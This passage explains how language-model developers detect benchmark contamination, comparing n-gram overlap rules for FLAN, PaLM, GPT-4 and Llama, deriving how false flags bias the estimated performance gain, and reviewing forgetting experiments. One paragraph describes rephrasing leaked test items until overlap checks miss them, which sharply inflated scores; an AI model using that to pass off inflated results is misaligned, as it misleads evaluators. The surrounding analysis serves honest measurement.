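The long item is a 120-token contract clause, with an average of 4.5 letters per token. It isn't in the corpus either, but it is mostly legal boilerplate. Seven separate 14-token runs each appear in a different real contract, and nothing else matches.

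The table also includes altered copies that did leak. In the copy of the river question, "which" replaces "that". In the copy of the contract clause, the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th words are different. A flag in the first two columns of results is false, and "no flag" in the last two is a missed item.

| Rule | River question, unseen | Contract clause, unseen | River question, leaked with one change | Contract clause, leaked with five changes |
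|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN: any match, n = 10 for the question and 13 for the clause | flag | flag | no flag | flag |
| PaLM: 70% of 8-grams | flag | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| GPT-4: three random strings | no flag | 49% chance of a flag | no flag | 84% chance of a flag |
| Llama 2: 80% of tokens, minimum match 10 | flag | flag | no flag | flag |
| Llama 2: 80% of tokens, minimum match 20 | no flag | no flag | no flag | flag |

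### PaLM: most of the item must match

Google introduced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. According to Jiang and colleagues, its developers counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred at least once in the training data. (Singh and colleagues' summary of earlier methods lists 13 tokens for PaLM instead.)

This rule keeps a stray match, such as a famous quotation or a sentence of boilerplate, from flagging a long item. The contract clause has 113 8-grams. Its seven matching 14-token runs contain seven 8-grams each, so 49 match, or 43%, and the clause passes. The river question has only five 8-grams, and the travel page contains four of them, or 80%, so the rule flags the river question even though the two questions have different answers.

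However, the rule misses edited copies. Changing one word alters up to eight 8-grams. Five changes to the contract clause can alter 40, leaving 65% that still match, just under the threshold. Changing one word in every 25 is enough to keep any long item from being flagged.

PaLM's developers also recognised the problem of copied passages in benchmarks such as BoolQ, but a 70% threshold doesn't solve it. If a copied passage makes up 100 of an item's 120 tokens, 93 of the item's 113 8-grams (82%) match, and the rule flags it. Singh and colleagues list SQuAD 2.0 and ReCoRD, both built on passages, among the ten benchmarks in PaLM's contamination results. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that PaLM's developers, like GPT-3's, found mostly small differences in performance between clean and contaminated sets.

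### GPT-4: three random strings

For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced its earlier matching rule with the one described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The developers removed all spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, leaving only letters and digits. They then picked three 50-character strings at random from each item and flagged the item if any of the three occurred in a training document. If an item had fewer than 50 characters, they searched for the whole item.

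Fifty letters are roughly ten or eleven English words, so each string is about as long as the n-grams in GPT-3's check. But an item gets only three chances of an accidental match, however long it is. At a 2% chance per string, the probability of a false flag is about 6%, compared with 64% under the any-match rule for an item with 50 windows.

The river question has 49 letters, so the check searches for the whole question. The travel page doesn't contain it, so the item passes. But the item would match any page that has the same question about New Orleans in the same words, and a common quiz question may appear on many pages. For the contract clause, about a fifth of the possible strings lie wholly inside a matching run, so there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three randomly drawn strings does. Another draw could reverse the result.

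Sampling also causes the check to miss items. It misses the altered contract clause about one time in six, when all three strings include a changed word. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences between the test and training text could hide a match. It also acknowledged false positives, which it said might increase because the check used the question or its context but never the answer, and sometimes left out the multiple-choice options.

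The results on school and professional exams suggest that passages still caused false flags. The check flagged 45 of 55 multiple-choice questions in the Advanced Placement English literature exam and 35 of 55 in US history, but none of the 400 items in the bar exam. Literature and history exams often reprint published texts, which are likely to be on the web without the exam questions. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4 scored 64% on the 39 flagged questions and 84% on the other 61, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. Across the exams, removing flagged questions raised the score about as often as it lowered it, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

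For DROP, the flag rate was about 21%, compared with 93% for GPT-3 and 99% for FLAN. A different version of Wikipedia, or a search for the question without its passage, could explain such a large fall. Random sampling can't, since every string in a fully copied passage matches.

### Llama 2: matched tokens and scattered fragments

Meta's developers objected that a rule that flags an item for any match doesn't show how much of the item is in the corpus. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, they counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a run of more than 10 tokens that occurred in both the item and the training data. An item's contamination score was the share of its tokens that were contaminated. They labeled items below 20% "clean" and items at 80% or above "dirty".

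Unlike PaLM's rule, this one allows up to four mismatched tokens within a run, though not among its first ten tokens or at its end. This lets the check recognise the altered contract clause, which PaLM's rule misses. It doesn't help with the altered river question, because the changed word is the eighth. The developers also departed from PaLM's method by searching for each item as the model would receive it, including the wording of the prompt, so any fixed instructions counted towards the score.

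Like the baker problem, the unseen contract clause gets a high score from short, scattered matches. Its seven matching runs cover 98 of its 120 tokens, or 82%, so it counts as dirty, although no training document contains more than 14 tokens of it. Meta's developers recognised this problem, known as fragmentation, and noted that a model is very unlikely to have seen such pieces assembled in the right order.

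To address this, they repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. At 20 tokens, the contract clause's score falls from 82% to zero. The river question's score also falls to zero, but only because a 12-token item can't contain a 20-token match. The question would not be flagged even if the corpus contained an exact copy, unless the surrounding prompt had leaked too.

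The developers then tested whether the flags were related to performance. They divided each benchmark at both thresholds, which produced four overlapping groups: clean (below 20%), not clean (20% or above), not dirty (below 80%) and dirty (80% or above). For each group they calculated

Z = (X̄ − μ) / σ

where X̄ is the group's average score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation one would expect for a random group of the same size. If contamination had helped, the clean group should do worse than the rest and the dirty group better. They concluded that a benchmark was affected only if Z was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups. Where several minimum lengths met this condition, they reported the longest.

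Besides HellaSwag, the humanities part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, met the criterion. With a minimum match of 50 tokens, the largest Llama 2 model scored 85.8% on the 520 dirty humanities items, compared with an expected 65.3% on a random group of the same size. The standard deviation for a group of that size is about 2.1 points, so Z is 9.8. The smallest model gained less, scoring 56.9% compared with an expected 42.8%. Memorisation would be expected to help a larger model more, and scattered fragments can't explain matches of 50 tokens. But a quoted passage could be that long, and the test doesn't rule out that the dirty items were simply easier.

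The test is also less demanding than its four conditions make it seem, because each group is the complement of another. The conditions are still hard to meet when few items have leaked. If 100 of 10,000 items are dirty and a model that scores 65% overall gets all 100 right, Z is about 7 for the dirty group but only −0.7 for the not-dirty group, so the benchmark counts as unaffected. Those 100 items would have raised the overall score by only about a third of a point, so it is fair to ignore them when judging the score, but not when looking for leaked items.

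Jiang and colleagues tried the same division on small models whose corpus deliberately included every test item with its answer. On SQuAD, the dirty group scored 10.2 and the not-dirty group 11.4, so the comparison gave no sign of the leak. However, they report the same contamination scores for a model trained without the inserted items, so they seem to have calculated those scores from the original corpus. The "clean" items had leaked as well. The experiment is better evidence that comparing groups fails when the flags miss the leak than that the statistics are at fault.

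### Item length and the choice of n

In January 2024, Jiang and colleagues doubted that any single n could suit every benchmark. Many sentences in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, have fewer than eight words, so PaLM's rule can't score them. A much smaller n would produce matches, but mostly with phrases that carry little meaning.

They also applied the rules to training documents instead of test items and found the results very sensitive to the settings. PaLM's rule marked almost no documents, even with a smaller n and a lower threshold. Llama 2's rule with n = 6 marked 76% of documents as overlapping with SQuAD at a 70% threshold and 43% at an 80% threshold.

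Even a 12-word match can be almost meaningless. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give the example of two different MMLU algebra questions that each present two statements and offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Together with their letters, the options form an identical run of 12 words, so an any-match rule with n = 8 would flag one question if the other were in the corpus. GPT-4's 50-character strings are too long to fit inside the options, which have only 40 letters.

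Longer strings and higher thresholds make such accidents rarer, but they also make a leaked item easier to disguise. Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase test items until an overlap check no longer flagged them, then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the rephrased items. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Llama 2's own contamination check allows four mismatched tokens, but it would rarely catch such a copy because the first ten tokens of a run must still match exactly.

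## What false flags do to the estimate of inflation

All of these rules trade false flags against missed items, and the two errors affect the EPG differently. It follows from the definition of the EPG that random false flags do not bias the estimate if the check catches every contaminated item, but that each false flag lowers the estimate when the check misses some.

### The arithmetic

The calculation needs five quantities:

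- t, the share of the benchmark's items that are contaminated
- d, the number of points that contamination adds to the score on those items
- r, the share of contaminated items that the check flags
- q, the share of uncontaminated items that it flags by mistake
- f, the flag rate, which equals rt + q(1 − t)

Assume for now that flags are otherwise unrelated to difficulty, so that without contamination the model would have the same score, a, on flagged and clean items. Its score on the whole benchmark is then a + dt. The clean subset is a share 1 − f of the benchmark, and it still includes the contaminated items that the check missed, which are a share t(1 − r) of the benchmark. The score on the clean subset is therefore a + dt(1 − r)/(1 − f). Subtracting this from the whole score gives

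EPG = dt × (r − f)/(1 − f)

The true inflation is dt, and the fraction is the share of it that the EPG recovers. Suppose 10% of the items are contaminated and contamination adds 30 points on those items. The true inflation is then 3 points. The table compares a check that catches every contaminated item with one that catches 80% of them. The gap is the score on flagged items minus the score on clean ones.

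| Uncontaminated items flagged (q) | EPG, r = 1 | Gap, r = 1 | EPG, r = 0.8 | Gap, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 30.0 | 2.35 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 5.5 | 1.72 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 3.1 | −6.23 | −6.7 |

With r = 1, the EPG is correct for any value of q, because false flags remove uncontaminated items from the clean subset at random and leave its average score unchanged. But they also dilute the flagged group. When half the uncontaminated items are flagged, the gap falls from 30 points to 5.5, and it then understates the benefit of having seen an item. The EPG equals the gap times the flag rate, and it stays the same because the rise in the flag rate offsets the fall in the gap.

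With r = 0.8, the EPG is too low even without false flags, because a fifth of the contaminated items stay in the clean subset and raise its score. False flags lower it further by removing uncontaminated items from the subset, so the missed items make up a larger share of what remains. That share is 2% at q = 0, 4% at q = 0.5 and 10% at q = 0.8. At q = 0.8, the clean subset is as contaminated as the whole benchmark, and the EPG is zero. This happens whenever q = r (equivalently, f = r), because the check then flags contaminated and uncontaminated items equally often, and its flags don't help distinguish them. At q = 0.95, nearly a third of the "clean" items are contaminated, and the EPG is negative, which makes it look as if seeing the test harmed the model.

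Singh and colleagues saw the EPG fall on several benchmarks as they lowered the threshold and flagged more items, and they took this as a sign of false positives. By this arithmetic, random false flags alone would leave the EPG flat. A larger fall than chance would produce means that either contaminated items remained in the clean subset or the newly flagged items were harder than the rest.

The same pattern occurs in epidemiology with attributable risk, the share of disease cases associated with an exposure such as smoking. Epidemiologists can estimate it by comparing the whole population with its unexposed part, much as the EPG compares the whole benchmark with the clean subset. Wacholder, Benichou and colleagues (1994), in *Attributable risk*, point out that the estimate stays unbiased even if the "exposed" group includes some unexposed people, provided that the unexposed group contains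 no exposed people and the errors are unrelated to the disease. They therefore recommend a broad definition of exposure. GPT-3's developers chose a broad rule for a similar reason. However, Walter, Hsieh and Liu (2007), in *Effect of exposure misclassification on the mean squared error*, found that even when a classification catches every exposed person and so causes no bias, wrongly counting unexposed people as exposed can make the estimate much less precise.

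### Small clean subsets

Suppose the benchmark in the example has 10,000 items, and the check catches all 1,000 contaminated ones but also flags 95% of the others, leaving only 450 clean items. If the model scores about 50% on them, the standard error of that score, its typical chance variation, is about 2.4 points. The EPG is still 3 on average, but a single estimate could easily be 0 or 6. Without false flags, 9,000 clean items would remain, and the standard error would be about half a point.

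Singh and colleagues test whether an EPG is significant by dividing it by σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of item scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example this gives about 1.3, well below the usual cut-off of about 2. Their formula treats the clean subset as a separate sample, although it is part of the benchmark. Multiplying σ/√N by √f corrects for this. The correction matters when few items are flagged but barely changes the result here.

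Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) give figures in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* that show the problem on a small benchmark, HumanEval. They searched training corpora for the reference solutions to programming problems and scored the closest match to each from 0 to 100. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the largest StarCoderBase model (15.5 billion parameters) solved 50 of them.

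| Problems removed | Problems left | Score on those left | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 100 | 133 | 22.6% | 7.9 |
| Similarity above 90 | 99 | 15.2% | 15.3 |
| Similarity above 80 | 60 | 20.0% | 10.5 |

The EPG falls in the last row because the model had solved only 3 of the 39 additional problems removed. Those problems may have been hard ones that were falsely flagged, or the drop may be due to chance, since the standard error with 60 problems is about five points.

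Meta's developers had the same difficulty with much larger models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) leaves out benchmarks with too few clean or contaminated items for a significant result, and some with erratic estimates. For some others, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 8-gram overlap gave such high contamination scores that no good estimate was possible even with higher thresholds. A larger benchmark would help only if it supplied more clean items. Singh and colleagues suggest inspecting the items by hand or testing directly for memorisation when a check flags nearly everything.

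### When flagged items are easier or harder

So far, flagged and clean items have been equally difficult. Now let h be the number of points by which the model would do better on the flagged items even if it had seen none of them. If the flagged items are harder, h is negative. Flagged items make up a share f of the whole benchmark and none of the clean subset, so the difference adds fh to the EPG:

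EPG = dt × (r − f)/(1 − f) + fh

This selection term can make an uncontaminated benchmark look inflated. If a check flags half of such a benchmark and the flagged items are 6 points easier, the EPG is 3, the same as the true inflation in the earlier example. This happened with GPT-3's anagrams, because many of the flagged puzzles already displayed their solutions. The term can also hide inflation. With r = 1 and q = 0.5, flagged items that were 5.5 points harder would cancel the true 3 points. Because the term is proportional to f, even a small difference in difficulty causes a noticeable error when a check has many false flags.

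The same problem arises without any false flags if the leaked items are unusually easy or hard. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) examines this in simulations with 500 test items, 30% of them contaminated. Removing the contaminated items recovers the uninflated score if contamination is random, but not if it is related to difficulty.

Two extreme cases show how far the EPG can be from the true inflation. Suppose 150 of 500 items leaked, the check flags exactly those 150, and the model would have answered 250 of the 500 correctly without the leak. If it would have answered all 150 leaked items correctly anyway, its score stays at 50% and the true inflation is zero. But it gets only 100 of the 350 clean items right, or 28.6%, so the EPG is 21.4 points. If it would instead have got all 150 wrong and the leak corrects every one, its score rises to 80%, a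 true inflation of 30 points. It gets 250 of the 350 clean items right, or 71.4%, so the EPG is only 8.6 points. In such cases, the paper also estimates how the model would have answered the contaminated items if it had not seen them.

One way to measure h is to test a model trained on other data. Riddell and colleagues did this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For 104 of the 500 test problems, they found a match with a similarity score of 100 in the Stack, the code collection on which StarCoderBase trained. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the rest, which gives an EPG of 7.8 points. CodeGen-NL, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same 104 problems, against 19.6% of the whole benchmark and therefore about 21.7% of the rest. Only 2 of the 104 also had a match in the part of the Pile that Riddell and colleagues searched.

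The problems that StarCoderBase had seen were therefore harder for CodeGen-NL, by about 10 points. If the difference were the same for StarCoderBase, the selection term would be about −2 points, and the effect of exposure would be nearly 10 points, which is more than the EPG. This correction is rough, because a much weaker model may find different problems hard. The method also needs corpora with little overlap. On HumanEval, 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also had one in the Stack, so neither model could serve as an unexposed control for the other.

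A comparison like this would also help with *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which estimates an EPG of 5.4 points for the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. The study sampled nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and searched the web for each question. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its 8-grams appeared in the top five results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. It flagged 18.1% of the science and mathematics questions. The second condition guards against false flags from loosely related pages, but it may also favour easy questions, because widely known answers are easier to find online. Finding a question on the web also doesn't establish that a given model trained on it.

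The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. At a flag rate of 18.1%, an EPG of 5.4 points means the model scored about 30 points higher on flagged questions than on the others. Even if it answered every flagged question correctly, its overall score could be no higher than about 76%. At the same flag rate, a model that scored 90% overall could have an EPG of at most 2.2 points.

### Long problems and stock phrasing

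Length could make false flags fall mostly on hard items. An any-match rule more often flags long word problems, which may also be harder because they have more to keep track of. This is a hypothesis, but the effect could be large. If half the items in an uncontaminated benchmark have 57 tokens and half have 100, a check that uses 8-grams, with a 2% chance of a match per window, flags about 64% of the short items and 85% of the long ones. A model that scores 80% on the short items and 60% on the long ones then has an overall score of 70% but a clean score of about 74%, so the EPG is about −4 points. A coverage rule tends to flag short items more often, so it could produce a positive EPG from the same answers.

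Some evidence suggests that longer problems are harder. *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024) found that the GSM8K problems GPT-3.5-turbo solved were significantly shorter than those it failed. It also reports that length still mattered after accounting for the number of solution steps. But GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and the effect would have little room to appear in a model that solves almost every GSM8K problem. For code, Riddell and colleagues saw no apparent relation between the length of an MBPP solution and either its similarity to the corpus or the model's accuracy. However, their similarity score adjusts for length. A rule that flags an item on any n-gram match does not, so it could still falsely flag long items more often.

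Neither study tests whether the word problems that an n-gram check flags are harder than the rest. The method in *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* (2024) could be adapted to test this. The paper uses features of the wording and mathematics of GSM8K problems to train classifiers that predict which problems several models consistently solve or fail. Adding the flag as a feature would show whether flagged problems are harder than unflagged ones of similar length and complexity.

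Stock phrasing may have the opposite effect. Conventional wording is more likely to match unrelated documents, and an item that uses it may be easier because the model was trained on many similar texts. This too is a hypothesis, and the available evidence doesn't separate how easy an item is from the model's exposure to it. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions most resembled its training data, and 22% of the tenth that resembled it least. Riddell and colleagues also describe an exception, in which the task is to find the closest number smaller than n. The reference solution just returns n − 1, and similar code appears at least ten times in the corpus, but the model still failed. They suggest that such simple code may be hard to associate with any particular description.

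Singh and colleagues note that a lenient check may pick out training text that helped the model to generalise, which isn't always contamination. They also warn that searching many unsuitable metrics for the highest EPG could favour those that flag easy items, a risk for anyone who uses the EPG to choose a threshold.

Auditors can reduce the selection term by comparing items of similar difficulty. *Excess Separability* does this with a panel of reference models, but the panel must itself be uncontaminated, which is hard to verify for a public benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids comparing different items by testing models on the original wording of each item and on a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A model that has memorised the original should do better on it than on the paraphrase. This method depends on the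 paraphrase being no harder than the original. It could also underestimate contamination, because memorising one wording can help a model with others. For example, the Llama 2 model that Yang and colleagues trained on rephrased test items made large gains on the originals.

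## 2024: judging a metric by the gain it reveals

False flags distort the estimate of how much contamination inflates a model's score, so that estimate should help show whether the flags are right. If a model does no better on the items that a rule flags than on the others, the rule may have flagged the wrong items. In November 2024, Singh and colleagues used this idea to choose between rules. Nobody knew which benchmark items had leaked into the corpora they studied, so they couldn't count a rule's errors directly. They assumed that a good rule flags items on which the model has an undue advantage, and they preferred rules that produced a higher estimated performance gain (EPG).

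The study compared four metrics. The n-gram share, which is PaLM's rule, is the proportion of an item's n-grams that match the corpus, and the token share is the proportion of its tokens that do. The third metric, Llama 2's version of the token share, can tolerate a few mismatched tokens and keeps capitals and punctuation. The fourth, the longest match, was new. All four measured n-gram length in tokens.

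Singh and colleagues applied the metrics to 13 benchmarks and seven models, or 91 model-benchmark pairs. Four were Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. The Pythia models had trained on the Pile, and the Llama 1 models on a larger corpus that Meta had assembled. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they searched for the question together with its correct answer.

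### Reading the curve

For each pair, they lowered the threshold step by step from 1 to 0 and plotted the EPG against the share of the benchmark flagged. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 items correctly, or 60%. At a high threshold, a metric flags 100 items, 90 of which the model answered correctly. The model answered 510 of the other 900 correctly, or 56.7%, so the EPG is 3.3 points. If a lower threshold flags 300 more items, the change in the EPG depends on how the model did on those 300.

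| Correct answers among the 300 newly flagged items | Score on the 600 items left | EPG (points) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 (65%) | 52.5% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 170 (56.7%) | 56.7% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 150 (50%) | 60.0% | 0 | 0 |

The curve rises if the model did better on the newly flagged items than on those still in the clean subset, and falls if it did worse. Singh and colleagues take a rising curve to mean that the metric is finding contaminated items, and a falling one to mean that it is adding false flags. But random false flags leave the curve flat, as in the middle row, and false flags on easy items make it rise.

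The z-score in the last column is the EPG divided by its standard error, calculated with the formula given earlier. It was 2.0 before the threshold fell. In the middle row, the EPG is unchanged, but the z-score drops to 1.7 because the clean subset is smaller. Singh and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest z-score for each pair. When two thresholds give the same EPG, this rule selects the one that flags fewer items, so it rejects random false flags that leave the EPG unchanged.

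The plots also make different metrics comparable. A score of 0.3 means different things for the n-gram share and the longest match, but the curve depends only on how a metric ranks the items.

### The longest match

To calculate the new metric, a program finds every run of eight tokens that occurs in both the item and the corpus. It extends each match left and right for as long as the item and the training document agree, then divides the length of the longest match by the length of the item.

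Counting only the longest match lowers the earlier contract clause's token share from 0.82 to 0.12, because its overlap with real contracts is split across seven scattered matches. This helps templated items in the same way, since only the longest piece of fixed wording between two slots counts.

This makes the metric worse at detecting a leaked item that someone has edited. The leaked copy of the clause, with a different word about every 20 words, has no unbroken match longer than 20 tokens. It scores 0.17, barely above the clause that never leaked. Tolerating four mismatches would raise its score to at least 0.8. But in practice, Singh and colleagues found that allowing up to five mismatches hardly changed how Llama 2's metric ranked the items of any benchmark. They suspect this is because the allowance covers only substituted tokens, not inserted or deleted ones.

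The protection against templates also depends on the threshold. For the longest match, the thresholds with the highest z-scores were low, between 0.05 and 0.23. The shortest match that counts is eight tokens, so any match in an item of fewer than 100 tokens gives a score above 0.08. Singh and colleagues selected 0.08 as the threshold for the programming benchmark MBPP. At that threshold, the longest match flags the same short items as a rule that accepts any 8-token match. The metric ranks items like the baker problem, with a score of 0.45, and the templated item, with a score of 0.33, below genuine copies, but both would still exceed every threshold between 0.05 and 0.23.

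### 54 pairs against 33 to 37

The longest match found a significant EPG in far more pairs than the other metrics did.

| Metric | Pairs with a significant EPG | Average highest z-score in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram share | 37 | 6.8 |
| Token share | 36 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2's token share | 33 | 7.7 |
| Longest match | 54 | 6.3 |

The averages in the last column favour Llama 2's metric only because the pairs in which it found no significant gain are left out of its average. The longest match found a significant gain in 17 more pairs than the n-gram share did. Of these, 11 come from MBPP and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, where no other metric found a significant gain. Another four come from MMLU, where the longest match found a gain for all seven models and the n-gram share for three.

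Some of these gains are only just significant. The average z-score on MBPP was 2.3, and Singh and colleagues tried many thresholds for each z-score and kept the best, which makes it easier for chance to produce a value above 2. However, their formula for the standard error makes the z-scores too low. With the correction described earlier, a reported z-score of 2 becomes about 2.8 when a metric flags half the items. Neither problem casts doubt on the very high z-scores on some other benchmarks.

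No metric was best in every case. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which use likelihood scoring, the longest match ranked items less well than the other metrics. Singh and colleagues suggest that even short, unrelated matches make the correct answer text more probable, and they question whether such matches should count as contamination. For the Pythia models on TriviaQA, the two metrics that kept capitals and punctuation did better than the two that removed them.

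With the best metric and threshold for each pair, the flag rate averaged more than 50% on eight of the 13 benchmarks for the Llama 1 corpus. The largest Llama 1 model had an estimated performance gain (EPG) of 18 points on HumanEval and at least 10 on MMLU and PIQA. The gains for the Pythia models were mostly between 2 and 8 points. Singh and colleagues concluded that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination. The estimates are large enough to justify concern, but at these flag rates they are sensitive to any difference in difficulty between flagged and clean items.

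### Long n-grams and rare strings

Singh and colleagues tested values of 8, 10, 13 and 20 for n and found that, in almost every case, the larger values missed items that had contributed to the EPG. In the Llama 1 corpus, 67.9% of PIQA items had at least one matching 8-gram, but only 33.8% had a matching 10-gram. For the largest Llama 1 model, the EPG was higher with n at 8 than with n at 10 or more, where it never rose much above 4 points. Eight was the smallest value they tried, so the result doesn't show that a smaller n would be worse. They also doubted whether short matches amount to contamination on some benchmarks, including PIQA.

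They also tested whether a check should ignore rare strings, since a model might learn little from a string that occurs once in more than a trillion tokens. They repeated the analysis with the n-gram share, counting only n-grams that occurred at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times. These thresholds either made no difference or made the check miss items on which the models did better. They therefore recommend counting a match even if the string occurs only once.

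OpenAI did the opposite when it filtered GPT-3's training data, ignoring strings found in more than ten documents. That rule can miss an item that many websites have copied, whereas a rule that ignores rare strings can miss one that leaked only once. Singh and colleagues never tested an upper limit on frequency, so their result isn't evidence against exempting boilerplate. A check could count strings that occur once and still ignore a licence text that occurs 45,000 times.

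### Half the items flagged, no measurable gain

On three benchmarks, no metric showed a significant EPG for any model. Two of these were COPA, which asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or result of another, and SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. Lenient thresholds flagged up to about half the items in each, and under the study's premise these flags are false.

COPA is too small to support that conclusion. Singh and colleagues used a version with 100 items, so flagging half leaves 50. For a model that scores between 50% and 85%, the standard error is then 5 to 7 points, and the EPG would have to reach 10 to 14 points to be significant. A substantial benefit from leaked items could therefore have gone unnoticed.

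SIQA is better evidence because, with about 1,900 items, an EPG of a little over 3 points would have been significant. A separate search also suggests that its matches were short. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured the longest match between several benchmarks and a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. They found little overlap with SIQA but some nearly complete matches with MMLU and BoolQ. Common wording would be expected to produce many short matches and few long ones. However, the sample is much smaller than the Llama 1 corpus, so the corpus could contain copies that the sample lacks.

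### How Meta applied the method to Llama 3

Meta's developers largely followed this approach when they audited Llama 3. They scored each item by the share of its tokens that were part of an 8-token sequence found at least once in the training data. For each benchmark, they chose the threshold that gave the largest significant estimated performance gain (EPG) across models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The table gives some of their results.

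| Benchmark | Flag rate | EPG, 8B model | EPG, 70B model | EPG, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| SIQA | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |

The estimated gains for SIQA are smaller than the 3 points that Singh and colleagues' test could have detected, so the Llama 1 models may have had a similar gain that the test missed. PIQA's EPG is nearly the same for all three models, although the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in GPT-3 and argued that the flagged PIQA items were just easier, since a larger model should memorise more. Singh and colleagues offer another explanation for why larger models sometimes gain no more than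 smaller ones, which is that a model that already answers most items correctly has little room to benefit from a leak.

The last two rows show what can happen when the largest gain decides the threshold. AGIEval consists of questions from exams written for people. The 70B model scored 64.6% on it, so an EPG of 19.9 means it scored about 45% on the clean subset. That subset is 2% of the benchmark and contains the questions that overlap least with a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Questions that unusual may well be harder than the rest. Flagging 99% of QuAC would leave about 70 clean items if the test set is the same size as in GPT-3's audit. That audit also flagged 99% of QuAC and estimated an EPG of −9.8 points.

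The token shares on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval and MBPP were too high to estimate a gain, and Meta's developers wrote that these four benchmarks might need other detection methods. The longest match is an obvious candidate, because in Singh and colleagues' comparison on MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP, it found a significant gain in more pairs than the token share did. It is not known whether the longest match would still separate the items in a corpus roughly ten times larger.

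### Leaked items that bring no gain

Experiments that deliberately insert test items into training data show that a model can be trained on an item and do no better on it. This contradicts the premise that useful flags come with a gain. The *Hubble* project trained pairs of models on the same corpus, with and without inserted benchmark items. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares the accuracy of the project's two 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens.

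| Copies of each item in the corpus | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 |
| 1 | −1.0 |
| 4 | +5.3 |
| 16 | +18.6 |
| 64 | +35.8 |
| 256 | +38.1 |

An overlap check would correctly flag the items inserted once, but the method would then classify those flags as false. The effect depends on corpus size. *Hubble* reports that when the corpus had only 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PIQA and two other benchmarks.

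Small models also benefit less from a leak. In the *Hubble* experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised inserted text after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter model. This may be one reason the Pythia models showed no gains on heavily flagged benchmarks.

A model may also have learned an item and then forgotten it. Bordt and colleagues studied this by inserting questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of small models. In one experiment, a model with 124 million parameters saw some questions up to 144 times early in training. It was then trained on new text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount, which is the ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter that an influential study had recommended. After that, it did no better on those questions than on questions it had never seen. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the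 model never completely forgot the questions.

They then trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, four times each. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on PIQA and HellaSwag, and there was no significant difference on the other two benchmarks.

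Part of the cause is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the model's parameters slightly at every training step. The contribution of an early step therefore fades unless later text renews it. Each later step multiplies that contribution by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the weight decay. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot even faster than the product of these factors implies. From the product alone, they estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They could not test a model that large, and they had to assume a value for its weight decay.

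These results help explain the missing gains in some Pythia models more than in others. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 11 times the Chinchilla amount, well within the range where Bordt and colleagues saw complete forgetting. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it is only about 1.3 times the Chinchilla amount, so forgetting is a much weaker explanation.

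Finally, the leaked text may be in a form that doesn't help the model. Bordt and colleagues found a web page that contains a science question from the ARC-Easy benchmark, word for word, followed by all four options. The longest match is nearly the whole question, but the list of options doesn't show which one is correct. Format can matter even when the answer has leaked. In the *Hubble* experiments, models trained on Winogrande items in one format did worse on those items in another format than on items they had not been trained on, so an auditor would measure a negative EPG on items that were certainly in the corpus.

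Singh and colleagues discuss this limitation, and argue that contamination with no effect on the score hardly matters to someone interpreting it. They accept that their method cannot show that items leaked but did no harm, and that it cannot tell true flags from false ones when a metric flags almost all or almost none of a benchmark.

### Gains that come from easy items

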